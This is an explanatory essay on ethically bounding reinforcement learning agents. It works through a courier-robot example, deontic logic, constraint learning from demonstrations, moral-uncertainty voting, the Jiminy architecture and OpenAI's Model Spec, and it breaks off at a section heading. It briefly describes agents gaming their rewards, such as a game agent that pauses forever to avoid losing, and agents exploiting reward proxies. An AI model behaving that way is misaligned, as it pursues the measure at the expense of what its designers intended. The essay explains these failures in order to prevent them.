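# Explaining and bounding ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

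## What reinforcement learning is and what it means to bound it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to do a task by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated street or a set of software tools. After an action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down the right move in every situation. But training pushes the agent towards whatever raises the reward, so a moral limit that the designers left out has no influence on the result. Ethical bounding tries to supply such limits and ensure that the agent keeps to them.

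The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, write it as five items, ⟨S, A, R, T, γ⟩. S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. So an agent can keep to a norm such as "pass the school at most once a day" only if its state includes a count of the day's trips.

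One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward over the episode, with later rewards discounted:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. It may fix a single action for each state or give every action a probability. The optimal policy has the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over chance, since the same action can have different outcomes.

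Many algorithms look for that policy by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An agent with accurate values for the optimal policy has no more planning to do, because in each state it can simply pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, which Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses to train agents that follow norms, gets the estimates from experience. The agent observes its state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r, finds itself in a new state s′, and corrects its old estimate:

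Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the previous estimate. The loop then repeats. The agent must sometimes try actions that do not look best, which is called exploration, because otherwise it would never find out what they lead to.

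In a small task the estimates fit in a table, but in a large one a neural network replaces the table, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. Nowé (2024) observes in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning* that the older representations guaranteed that learning would settle on a policy but severely limited the tasks it could handle, while deep reinforcement learning gives much richer behaviour but is less transparent.

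Language models are the extreme case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes text generation as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Even with the smaller vocabulary, three tokens allow more than 30 trillion continuations, too many to check one by one. When a language model works as an agent with tools, the state becomes the whole history of its observations and actions. In the set-up of *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward again comes only at the end, as a weighted sum of several criteria, mainly task completion but also others such as style or the use of particular tools. A designer could add an ethical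 criterion to such a sum. Whether that amounts to a bound is easier to see in a much smaller case.

### The courier example

A robot has to deliver a parcel from a depot to a customer by one of three routes. Its only reward comes on delivery and is larger the sooner the parcel arrives. The short cut through a playground gives a return of 10, an alley gives 9 and the road gives 8. Residents do not want a robot driving among children, so each trip through the playground counts as one violation. The road never leads to a violation, and the alley usually doesn't, but with probability 0.2 the alley's far end is blocked and the robot has to continue through the playground. The alley's return is 9 whether or not it is blocked, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

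| Route | Return | Chance of a violation | Violations to expect in 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Alley | 9 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Road | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With a reward for delivery alone, the action values at the depot are 10 for the playground, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 9 for the alley, and 8 for the road, so the optimal policy always chooses the playground. The learning has worked correctly, but the violations are in the last two columns of the table, and the agent learns only from the column before them.

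Suppose all three estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first trip through the playground raises its estimate to 5, the second to 7.5, the third to 8.75, and so on towards 10. Now take a courier that tries the road first and afterwards always picks the route with the highest estimate. It stays on the road for good, because the road's estimate climbs towards 8 while the other two stay at 0. This courier is harmless only because it happened to try the road first. If it also explores, learning more about the rewards makes its conduct worse, because it will eventually try the playground, commit a violation in doing so, and learn that the route is rewarding.

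### What a bound adds

A bound changes the problem from finding the policy with the highest expected return to finding the best policy among those that respect the norm. If the norm forbids the playground without exception, it rules out both the playground route and the alley, which sometimes ends in the playground. The road is the best remaining route. The bound lowers the courier's return by 2 units per delivery. Raising the playground's return from 10 to 1,000 would increase that loss but would not change the choice of route. A penalty subtracted from the reward would not reliably keep the courier out of the playground, because a large enough reward outweighs it.

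Alcaraz gives the reason for wanting the firmer version. Alcaraz helped design an earlier framework that turned ethical judgements into numbers and combined them with the reward for the task. Alcaraz now regards this as a mistake wherever norms are in force, because complying with a norm is an obligation, and no amount of good performance can make up for breaking it. In the same thesis, Alcaraz accepts such trade-offs in ethics more broadly, where compromise is normal. That seems right, and it means that bounding suits only some ethical questions. How much noise the courier may make under bedroom windows is a matter of degree, and a weight in the reward may express it well. Driving among children is a better candidate for a bound.

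Bounding an agent also requires a way to detect violations. One option is a labelled Markov decision process, in which each state has a set of labels. The ground with the swings would have the label "playground", and a program can check the courier's path against a norm that forbids states with that label.

Bounding, explaining and verifying are separate, and an agent can have any one of them without the others. The unbounded courier's behaviour has a complete and accurate explanation, which is that it drove through the playground because 10 is more than 9 or 8. A parent could learn from this why it happened, but the explanation doesn't justify it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make this complaint about agents trained on human feedback, whose decisions can be defended only by saying "it maximized the reward", which is uninformative. Often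 there isn't even a usable explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that Q-learning and similar algorithms produce a policy but no account of the reasoning behind it, so somebody has to construct that account separately.

Verifying means showing, by proof or with a stated probability, that a policy has a certain property. For the courier this is quick, as there are only four cases: playground, open alley, blocked alley and road. Watching it drive is less reliable. Ten test trips down the alley have a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of all passing without a violation, and an inspector who saw those ten trips might well approve the route. A policy trained within limits still needs to be checked. Alcaraz notes that penalising forbidden actions during learning gives designers no guarantee of what exactly the system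 has learnt. A proof also covers only the stated property, so a courier that provably never enters the playground may still be dangerous on the cycle path.

### Where the idea came from

In a 2016 workshop paper, Abel and colleagues mainly criticised systems in which designers write all the ethical rules in advance in a formal logic. They objected that such a system has no guidance in cases its rules do not cover and cannot learn what is right while it acts. They proposed that the agent should have to learn what is ethical. Their approach assumes a true ethical utility function that the agent cannot observe. This function is part of the hidden state of a partially observable Markov decision process, a version of the model in which the agent receives only clues about the state it is in.

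One of the paper's two test cases, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, that baking cakes for people is ethical and that killing them is. It can bake one cake, which is worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is. It can also ask a companion first without losing any utility. Without asking, baking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and killing has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking and then acting on the answer gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the best policy is to ask, which the paper calls sensible.

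With these numbers, asking is the best policy. But if the penalty for asking were above 0.5, the best policy would be to kill three people without asking, and even when the agent asks, it kills them if the companion answers "death". Nothing in this design bounds the agent's behaviour. The agent does whatever its ethical utility ranks highest given what it knows, so its behaviour depends on which utility functions the designers let it consider and how large the penalty is for learning more. Abel and colleagues were describing an idealised learner in a toy problem, though. They saw the penalty as an advantage, since an agent of this kind would not perform horrible experiments on people to learn whether such experiments are wrong. They also listed interpretability as an open problem and knew of no algorithm that could put an agent's predictions and values into compact, understandable words.

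The language of bounds comes from *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018). Rossi and Mattei observe that a useful agent needs freedom to find its own way to a goal, but that this freedom also produces behaviour nobody wanted, such as a game-playing agent that pauses the game forever to avoid losing. They argue that ethical principles should therefore limit this freedom and take priority over preferences and goals. In one of their examples, a film recommender for children learns constraints from parents' examples of what their children may and may not watch. These constraints are independent of its reward, so it does not recommend a forbidden film even if the child would love it.

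Rossi and Mattei's examples are less strict than their slogan. The recommender has a setting that the designer can adjust continuously from obeying only the learned constraints to obeying only the reward. Anywhere short of the first extreme, the reward can outweigh the constraints. Their other example compares a person's ranking of the options with an ethical ranking and looks for a compromise when the two are too far apart. Both are reasonable designs, but neither sets a limit that holds whatever the reward. Rossi and Mattei also asked who decides where the boundary lies, and whether a system built from ethically bounded parts is itself ethically bounded, but left both questions open.

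### The shape of the field

Work on ethical agents of this kind belongs partly to machine ethics and partly to AI alignment, both of which use reinforcement learning. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik distinguish the two fields by their aims. Machine ethics aims to build ethical theories into machines, while alignment aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is the best overview of the machine-ethics side. This systematic review covers publications up to the start of January 2024. The reviewers searched seven databases and got 605 hits. Selection left 62 papers, the figure given in the introduction, and a second filter for relevance to both subjects left 48. The reviewers found a steady rise in such work. Most of the papers did not state which ethics they were implementing,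 so the reviewers often had to infer it.

The most common method was to change the reward function. Of the 35 papers the review sorts by the component they modified, 22 did this, though that is fewer than half of the full 48. Eight altered the policy function, some of them alongside the reward, and only a handful modified anything else.

The weak point of this research was that methods were hard to compare, because research teams rarely shared test settings. Two papers trained agents on a Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counted as unethical, and four papers from a single team used a game about putting rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. In another setting, a robot cook learned which meals its owner liked, though the reviewers doubted that this had much to do with ethics. Because the settings differed, most papers compared their ethical agent with an agent that had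 no ethics. Beating such an agent shows that a method has some effect, but it doesn't help a builder choose between two methods.

That has begun to change. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) tests a way of steering an already trained agent, and one of its baselines is an earlier ethical agent trained with a penalty for predicted harm. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for moral alignment in sequences of decisions. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) answers the review's complaint most directly. It compares four ways of training ethical behaviour on three dilemmas in the simulated world Craftax, using one protocol that evaluates each episode individually. It concludes that when a later episode cannot make up for a violation, an agent that is ethical on average is not ethical. In the courier's alley, for example, the average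 of 0.2 violations describes no actual trip, because the robot either enters the playground or stays out of it each time.

Someone building a courier, or a language-model agent with access to a company's accounts, can work in roughly this order. First, a person decides what the agent may do and writes the decision in a form that a program can check. The builder then looks for problems in the reward, which may favour behaviour nobody intended, and in exploration, which can do harm before the agent has learnt anything. Next, the builder trains the agent within the limits by changing the reward or capping violations, and can add a shield that blocks forbidden actions while the agent runs. Once the agent is finished, somebody must explain its behaviour and, where possible, justify it. Verification comes last because a proof about one policy may not hold for the next version.

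## Deciding what the agent may do and putting it in a usable form

The courier robot's builder starts with a complaint from residents, who do not want a robot driving among children. A program cannot check this complaint as stated, so the builder has to decide what kind of requirement it expresses, whether to write it down as a norm or let the robot learn it from examples, and whose view counts if people disagree. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later because good training only makes the agent follow the wrong limit more reliably.

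### What kind of requirement it is

Knoks and Slavkovik sort moral vocabulary using metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies concepts common to morality, law, self-interest and other standards of conduct. Words such as "right", "wrong", "required" and "forbidden" have no degrees, while "good" and "bad" have degrees, allow for a neutral middle and depend on the alternatives. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. For example, the fact that children play on the ground counts against driving there, and the fact that a customer is waiting counts in favour. Responses can also be fitting or unfitting. Somebody who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes does the right thing, but the response doesn't fit the situation.

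A builder needs these distinctions because different parts of a learning system can express different things. It makes sense to call an action in a given state forbidden or a whole policy wrong, but a reward is a matter of degree. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward can express how good or bad something is, or perhaps how strongly something counts for or against an action, but not that the action is wrong. If the designer subtracts 50 for entering the playground, the robot learns that entering is bad by 50 units, not that it is forbidden.

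Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning on the way. You should save the child, but the promise still counts for something, which is why you owe your friend an apology. If the rescue earns a reward of 100 and the broken promise a penalty of 5, the agent receives 95, and nobody could tell from that total that there had been a promise. They argue that reasons come in different kinds and should be more than numbers that can always be added up.

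One remedy is a separate reward for each value. Knoks and Slavkovik examine a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which the agent maximises these rewards one after another, in a fixed order of rank. They prefer it to a single reward but find two faults. The ranking is the same in every situation, although a promise that matters less than a child's welfare in one situation may matter more in another. The ranking also includes the agent's own achievement, which a designer may place above some of the moral values, so the agent sometimes learns to put its task before morality.

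Someone who favours a single reward can answer part of this objection. A reward can depend on the state, so a promise can weigh more in some situations than in others, and an agent that has to act must compare its options somehow. These points fairly defend using a single reward to choose actions, but they don't help a person who later wants to know which considerations the agent took into account.

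The builder also has to choose among three styles of ethics, each with its own strengths. Deontological ethics uses rules, which are easy to read and check. A resident can understand "no driving in the playground" and can tell when the robot has broken it. Consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes, copes better with risk. A strict rule against the playground would exclude the alley even if the chance of a blockage were one in a million, and few residents would insist on that. Virtue ethics starts from character. A careful driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, even when running late and when no rule covers the situation.

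Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field has relied too much on rules and rewards. Designers must write rules in advance, so the rules fail in ambiguous or changing conditions, and an agent can comply with them without forming a lasting habit. Rewards often combine many moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs and can lead the agent to exploit the difference between the number and what it was supposed to measure. They would rather treat ethics as stable dispositions of the policy. They would test for a disposition by changing the agent's partners or reversing its incentives and seeing whether the conduct lasts.

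One method they recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning, adds a "virtue prior" π₀, a model policy that shows the desired tendency. Training then maximises

J = expected return − λL

where L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of π₀, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the prior pulls. In an earlier experiment, based on a game about a border inspector, a larger λ did bring the agent closer to the honest action.

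The courier shows the limits of this. If the prior always takes the road and λ is above 1.5, calculus gives a best policy that drives through the playground with probability 1.5/λ and otherwise takes the road. With λ = 15 that is one delivery in ten, or one in five if the playground's return rises from 10 to 12. So the disposition weakens as the incentive to abandon it grows, and no finite λ brings the probability to zero. Ghasemi and Crowley describe λ as a dial between competence at the task and moral conformity, but they don't rely on it for the gravest matters. In the architecture they sketch, a "deontic guard" first removes actions that violate non-negotiable constraints, and the system then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian one.

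Defenders of rules will see the guard as a concession, with some justification. Rules with exceptions and priorities are also less open to the charge of brittleness, and people can amend them by adding a line, while changing a habit requires retraining. Defenders of rewards can point out that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend several separate rewards instead of one, so their objection is to careless summing, not to the concern with outcomes. They also leave open whether every kind of ethical guidance in reinforcement learning must end up as a single number again. The part of their critique that survives concerns unforeseen cases, which a list of rules does not cover. It would be hard to argue against giving the courier a plain rule for the playground and trained caution for the rolling ball.

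### Writing the norm down

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation. In its notation, O(p) means "p is obligatory", F(p) means "p is forbidden" and P(p) means "p is permitted". F and P can both be defined using O. Forbidding p is the same as making its opposite obligatory, so F(p) is O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". Similarly, p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory. Obligations can also be conditional, and O(p | q) means that p is obligatory if q holds.

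The oldest system of this kind, Standard Deontic Logic, gives strange results in ordinary situations. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) works through several examples. If you ought to post a letter, the logic implies that you ought to post it or burn it, an obligation you could satisfy by burning it. If you ought to meet a friend for dinner and also ought to take your child to hospital, the two obligations conflict, which in this logic implies that everything is obligatory. People resolve such a conflict by giving the emergency priority.

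The most useful puzzle for someone building an agent is about a cottage with three norms: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The third norm is an exception, and where it applies a fence breaks no norm. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect once somebody has put up a fence that should not be there. Hatschka and colleagues warn that rewriting the second norm as an exception, "there may be a fence if it is white", loses the original obligation. A white fence is better than a green one but is still a violation.

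The builder of a courier robot could easily make the same mistake by writing "The robot may enter the playground if it leaves quickly", which permits the robot to dash through on every delivery. A better rule is "The robot must not enter the playground, and if it has entered it must leave at once", which forbids entry but still covers what the robot must do if it strays inside.

Defeasible deontic logic can express all of this. It is a logic in which a stronger rule may defeat the conclusion of a weaker one, and Hatschka and colleagues single it out among deontic logics for having both this feature and efficient automatic provers. Suppose the residents agree to one exception, for emergency medicine. In the logic's customary notation, the courier's norm takes three lines:

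r₁: ⇒ₒ ¬playground ⊗ leave

r₂: medicine ⇒ₚ playground

r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ₒ introduces an obligation and ⇒ₚ a permission. Rule r₁ requires the robot to stay out of the playground, and it applies in every situation because nothing precedes its arrow. The symbol ⊗ introduces a second obligation, to leave, which applies if the robot breaks the first. Rule r₂ permits the robot to be in the playground when the parcel holds emergency medicine. The last line gives r₂ priority over r₁. Without it, the two rules would block each other whenever the parcel held emergency medicine, and neither conclusion would follow.

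| Parcel | Where the robot is | What follows from the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Outside the playground | It must stay out |
| Ordinary | Inside the playground | It has committed a violation and must leave |
| Medicine | Outside the playground | It may enter |
| Medicine | Inside the playground | No violation, and no duty to leave |

Alcaraz distinguishes failing to comply with a norm from violating it, which matters when counting violations in the last row. A robot that carries medicine across the playground does not comply with the prohibition, but it does not violate it either, because the exception defeats the prohibition. If a monitor counted every entry into the playground as a violation, training on its reports would teach the robot not to deliver medicine.

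The rules also contain terms for things that no sensor can detect directly. Logicians define such terms with constitutive norms, which are rules about what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. The courier needs something like "being inside the fence counts as being in the playground". Somebody must then decide whether the path by the gate counts too, and two careful people may well disagree, as they may over the wording of a law.

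Setting priorities among norms also takes judgement. Hatschka and colleagues encode norms as constraints with levels and weights. A norm on a higher level overrides any number of norms on lower levels. Within a level the weights add up, so three obligations of weight 1 can together match one of weight 3. This is useful where several small duties add up to a large one. But if a builder puts the playground norm on the same level as punctuality, the two can again be traded off against each other, now within the logic, and the playground norm is no longer a bound. Rules in this form can be used to check a finished policy, or by a normative supervisor that reasons over them while the robot drives.

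### Learning the limit from examples

Some limits are hard to write down. A good driver knows how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist but may be unable to state a rule. If the builder has recordings of good drivers, inverse reinforcement learning can infer from them a reward that would explain the behaviour. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) use this method to find constraints in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*. The constraints are soft, meaning that breaking one carries a penalty and the agent tries to keep the total penalty low.

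To illustrate the method with the courier, suppose people made 100 recorded deliveries, 90 by road and 10 by the alley. On two of those ten, the alley was blocked and the person continued through the playground.

1. The method starts from the task without any constraint. It needs to know the ordinary rewards, here returns of 10, 9 and 8, and a list of features that might matter, such as "enters the playground".

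2. It predicts what people would do if they cared only about those rewards. It does not assume that they always choose the best route. The probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its return, so better routes are more likely but others still occur. This gives about 67% for the playground, 24% for the alley and 9% for the road. About 71 trips in 100 would then enter the playground, counting the blocked alleys.

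3. It compares the prediction with the recordings. People entered the playground twice, not 71 times, so the method attaches a penalty to the feature "enters the playground" and predicts again.

4. It keeps adjusting until the predicted frequencies match the recorded ones. Here they match at a penalty of about 16. The playground is then worth 10 − 16 = −6, the alley 9 − 0.2 × 16 = 5.8 and the road 8.

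5. If the builder wants a yes or no, a further formula compares the size of each penalty with the spread of the rewards and gives a probability that the feature is really constrained.

Glazier and colleagues tested the method on grids of 81 squares, with a penalty of 4 or slightly more for each move and 50 for breaking a constraint. In the harder tests, one move in ten went wrong at random. Given a modest margin of error, the method almost never identified a constraint that wasn't there, even from small sets of demonstrations. In 50 trials on new grids, an agent that began with constraints learnt on an earlier grid collected more reward and learnt faster than one that began with none. The constraints transferred because the method can attach a penalty to a feature, such as the colour of a square. A courier that has learnt a penalty for playgrounds can use it in another town, where a penalty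 for one square on the old map would be useless.

An agent with a learnt penalty will still take the penalised action if the return is high enough. With a penalty of 16, the courier would go back to the playground route as soon as that route's return exceeded 24. The people in the recordings might have refused any offer, but nobody offered them more than 10, so we can't tell from the recordings. If all 100 people had taken the road, every increase in the penalty would have fitted the data slightly better, and the final figure would have depended on when the training stopped.

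### Switching between two policies

An agent can also keep what it learnt from examples separate from what it learnt from reward. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, did this in Pac-Man, where eating a dot earns 10 points and winning earns 500. After swallowing a special capsule, Pac-Man can eat the temporarily "scared" ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers decided that eating ghosts was wrong, but the agent had to learn this from 100 demonstrations.

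One policy, trained on the game's own points, averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. Another was trained on a second reward function, inferred from the demonstrations, in which eating a ghost had a large negative weight. This policy averaged 1,269 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. It played well, since the maximum score on this board without eating ghosts is 1,370.

A third component, the orchestrator, decides at every step which of the two policies acts. It is a contextual bandit, a learner that picks among a few options based on a short description of the situation, which here was little more than the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The orchestrator learnt from a mixture of both rewards, with λ setting the share of the learnt reward. At moderate values of λ, it used the points policy while no ghost was scared, since no violation was possible, and switched to the policy learnt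 from examples as soon as one was. An observer can always see which policy is acting.

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly as λ increased. It ate many ghosts up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, so a designer who had chosen 0.2 would have seen no gradual change to indicate that the limit wasn't working. A rough calculation explains most of this. On the scale of the game's points, the learnt penalty for eating a ghost is about 930, while the ghost earns 200. Eating one therefore stops being worthwhile when λ exceeds 200/1,130, or about 0.18. The actual threshold is a little higher, probably because the orchestrator also counts later rewards.

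The demonstrations came from a trained agent rather than from people. Noothigattu and colleagues gave the agent an explicit penalty of 1,000 for eating ghosts, made it act at random 3% of the time to imitate human error, and recorded its games. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a rule that a programmer had already written, which is much easier than recovering one that nobody can state. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the reward inferred from the demonstrations also gives credit for eating dots and for winning, so it mixes playing well with behaving well, and they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. Glazier and colleagues add that the constraints cannot be taken out of this system and used elsewhere.

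### What demonstrations leave out

If several squares in a corner of the grid are forbidden but no sensible route passes near them, no method can learn from demonstrations that they are forbidden. For this reason, Glazier and colleagues report how often their method infers constraints that don't exist, but not how often it misses real ones. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but missed constraints are the dangerous ones for someone building an agent, because an agent that later explores the corner will find no penalty there.

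The same behaviour can also have different motives. People might avoid the alley because it sometimes leads into the playground, or because it is dark, and the 100 recordings fit either explanation. The difference matters once the council installs lights, because they remove only the second reason. Faultless demonstrations also don't teach contrary-to-duty obligations. If nobody in the recordings ever strays into a playground by mistake, the robot has no example of how to get out again. It likewise has no examples of rare exceptions such as the medicine parcel. Finally, the method assumes that the demonstrators behaved well, a weakness it shares with human feedback in general.

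All this favours writing down the few norms that matter most and having the agent learn the rest. Rossi and Mattei wanted to combine rules and data in this way, with rules for the ethical limits and data for the goal or the other way round, but noted that it was unclear how to compare a written rule with a learnt preference when the two disagree. One simple answer is to give written norms priority, though this assumes that people can agree on what to write.

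### When moral theories disagree

People may disagree about what an agent may do because they hold different views of ethics. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) proposes that an agent divide its confidence among several moral theories. Each theory gets a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the credences add to 1. The credences might come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. Each theory also has a function that scores every action and its immediate result, much as a reward function does.

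The obvious way to combine the theories, multiplying each score by the theory's credence and adding the results, works only if the scores share a scale, and there is no agreed way to give them one. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten changes the sum but not the preferences those scores represent. Nobody knows how many units of broken duty equal one unit of lost happiness, or whether that question has an answer.

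Ecoffet and Lehman's test cases are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless somebody intervenes. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to a track with two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism here counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as far worse than switching. The table uses their scores, with five people on the main track and a credence of 0.5 in each theory.

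| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Weighted sum, deontology's scores times ten | −20.5 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Variance voting | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

The weighted sum recommends switching. After the change of units it recommends doing nothing, although neither theory has changed its mind about anything.

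To avoid this, Ecoffet and Lehman use voting and require that a theory's influence depend only on its credence. In their Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory, and all learners get the same budget of votes for the episode. At every step, each learner spends votes for or against the available actions. The system multiplies each learner's votes by its theory's credence and chooses the action with the highest total. The learners train against one another until, ideally, none can do better by changing its strategy.

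They learn to vote tactically. Each puts its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence alone determines what the agent does. In the dilemma above, the agent pushes the man or does nothing and practically never switches, even when the credences are almost equal. In a simpler version with a single bystander on the side track, the number of people on the main track does not affect the outcome. The stakes have some effect when an episode contains two dilemmas in a row, because the learners then save votes for a second case that may be worse.

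Variance voting removes the tactics. The system subtracts the average from each theory's expected scores for the actions, then divides by their standard deviation, which measures their spread. When an agent meets many situations, the system averages the spread over them. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the units cancel. In our case, switching wins as a compromise (last row of the table). In the experiments, the method chose the compromise when the credences were close, and more often as the stakes rose.

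It has its own fault, which is that an option neither theory would ever choose can change the decision. Suppose the single-bystander version gains a "doomsday" action, with a score of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. This widens the spread of utilitarianism's scores far more than deontology's, so the differences between utilitarianism's other scores shrink after rescaling. If there are always five people on the main track, utilitarianism needs a credence of just over 0.5 to get the trolley switched without the doomsday action, and about 0.89 with it. Nash voting avoided this problem, but no method can avoid every problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule without chance must sometimes choose an option that every voter ranks below another, let irrelevant options affect the result, or make one voter a dictator.

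Ecoffet and Lehman do not favour either voting method, and their experiments use small grid worlds with a few hand-picked scores. Their approach suits choices where compromise is acceptable, but it does not set an ethical bound. A score of −4 does not capture the view that pushing the man is absolutely forbidden, and under either method the agent will push him if utilitarianism is given enough credence.

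### When the parties disagree

Stakeholders often have demands but no moral theory. The Jiminy architecture gives each stakeholder a representative inside the machine. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) illustrates it with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

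Each party contributes norms, and each norm is labelled with the values behind it. The parents hold that they should be told about bad behaviour and that, once they know, nobody should call the police. The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers, so it doesn't want to report them unless the law requires it. Under the law, it is illegal for a minor to smoke marijuana, and the police should be told about illegal behaviour. The child claims that smoking for medical purposes doesn't count as illegal.

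The system builds arguments from these norms and records which arguments attack which. It then looks for sets of arguments that are free of internal conflict and counter every attack from outside the set. The child's argument fails because the home has observed that the smoking is recreational. Two sets remain, one that supports calling the police and one that supports telling the parents without involving the police.

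To choose between them, the system ranks values, with legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Liao and colleagues consider two ways of comparing sets of values. Under the first, the home calls the police, because legality ranks at least as high as any value on the other side. Under the second, the two sets tie. The home's decision therefore depends on the ranking and the method of comparison, and the parties argued about neither. Liao and colleagues say they do not want a machine that always puts the law above the other parties. But with legality at the top, the first method does this in any conflict where only one side can appeal to legality.

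Even so, the argument is useful before the ranking is applied. It separates disputes about facts, such as whether the smoking was medical, from disputes about values, and it leaves a record of who objected to what. A later version of Jiminy, which Alcaraz describes, relies less on rank. It first checks whether the parties' arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it pools the parties' norms, in case their combined knowledge does. If that fails too, it applies rules that decide whose view comes first in that context. The courier's medicine exception might come from the pooling step, since the residents know about the children and the pharmacy knows which parcels are urgent, so neither could have written the norm alone.

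### A current written standard

For language models, the best-known attempt to write down what the agent may do is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did so because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

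Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five values on which the document now rests: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values combine different kinds of requirement. Harm minimisation includes respecting firm safety boundaries, which work as prohibitions, and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Honesty and care are closer to virtues. Care covers attention to the people affected, respect for social and professional norms, and reliable work.

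A chain of command determines which instructions apply when parties conflict. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This ranking of parties is much easier to apply than the smart home's ranking of values, but it is weaker at protecting people who are neither developers nor users. The residents around the playground, for example, would give the courier no instructions, so their protection would have to come from the firm boundaries, the attention to consequences and the value of care.

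A set of values guides conduct only if readers can tell what to do when the values conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the old version solid and the new one similar to it in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples do not show a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. This is a serious complaint about a document that relies on judgement. The courier would learn much more about its norm from the medicine parcel than from an ordinary parcel and an open road.

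Writing a standard does not ensure that a model follows it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to teach them its principles.

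## How the reward leads to conduct nobody intended

A written norm has no effect on a learning agent unless the reward, or some other part of the system, reflects it. Most unintended conduct starts with the reward. The reward may leave out a harm, or be given for something that usually, but not always, accompanies the goal. The program that reports violations may miss some of them, or the designer may have adjusted the reward values until one particular algorithm behaved well. Where people supply the reward by rating the agent, they may be unrepresentative or easy to fool. Some training environments even reward wrongdoing. Any of these faults could put a courier robot in the playground, and each needs a different repair.

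### Harms that cost nothing

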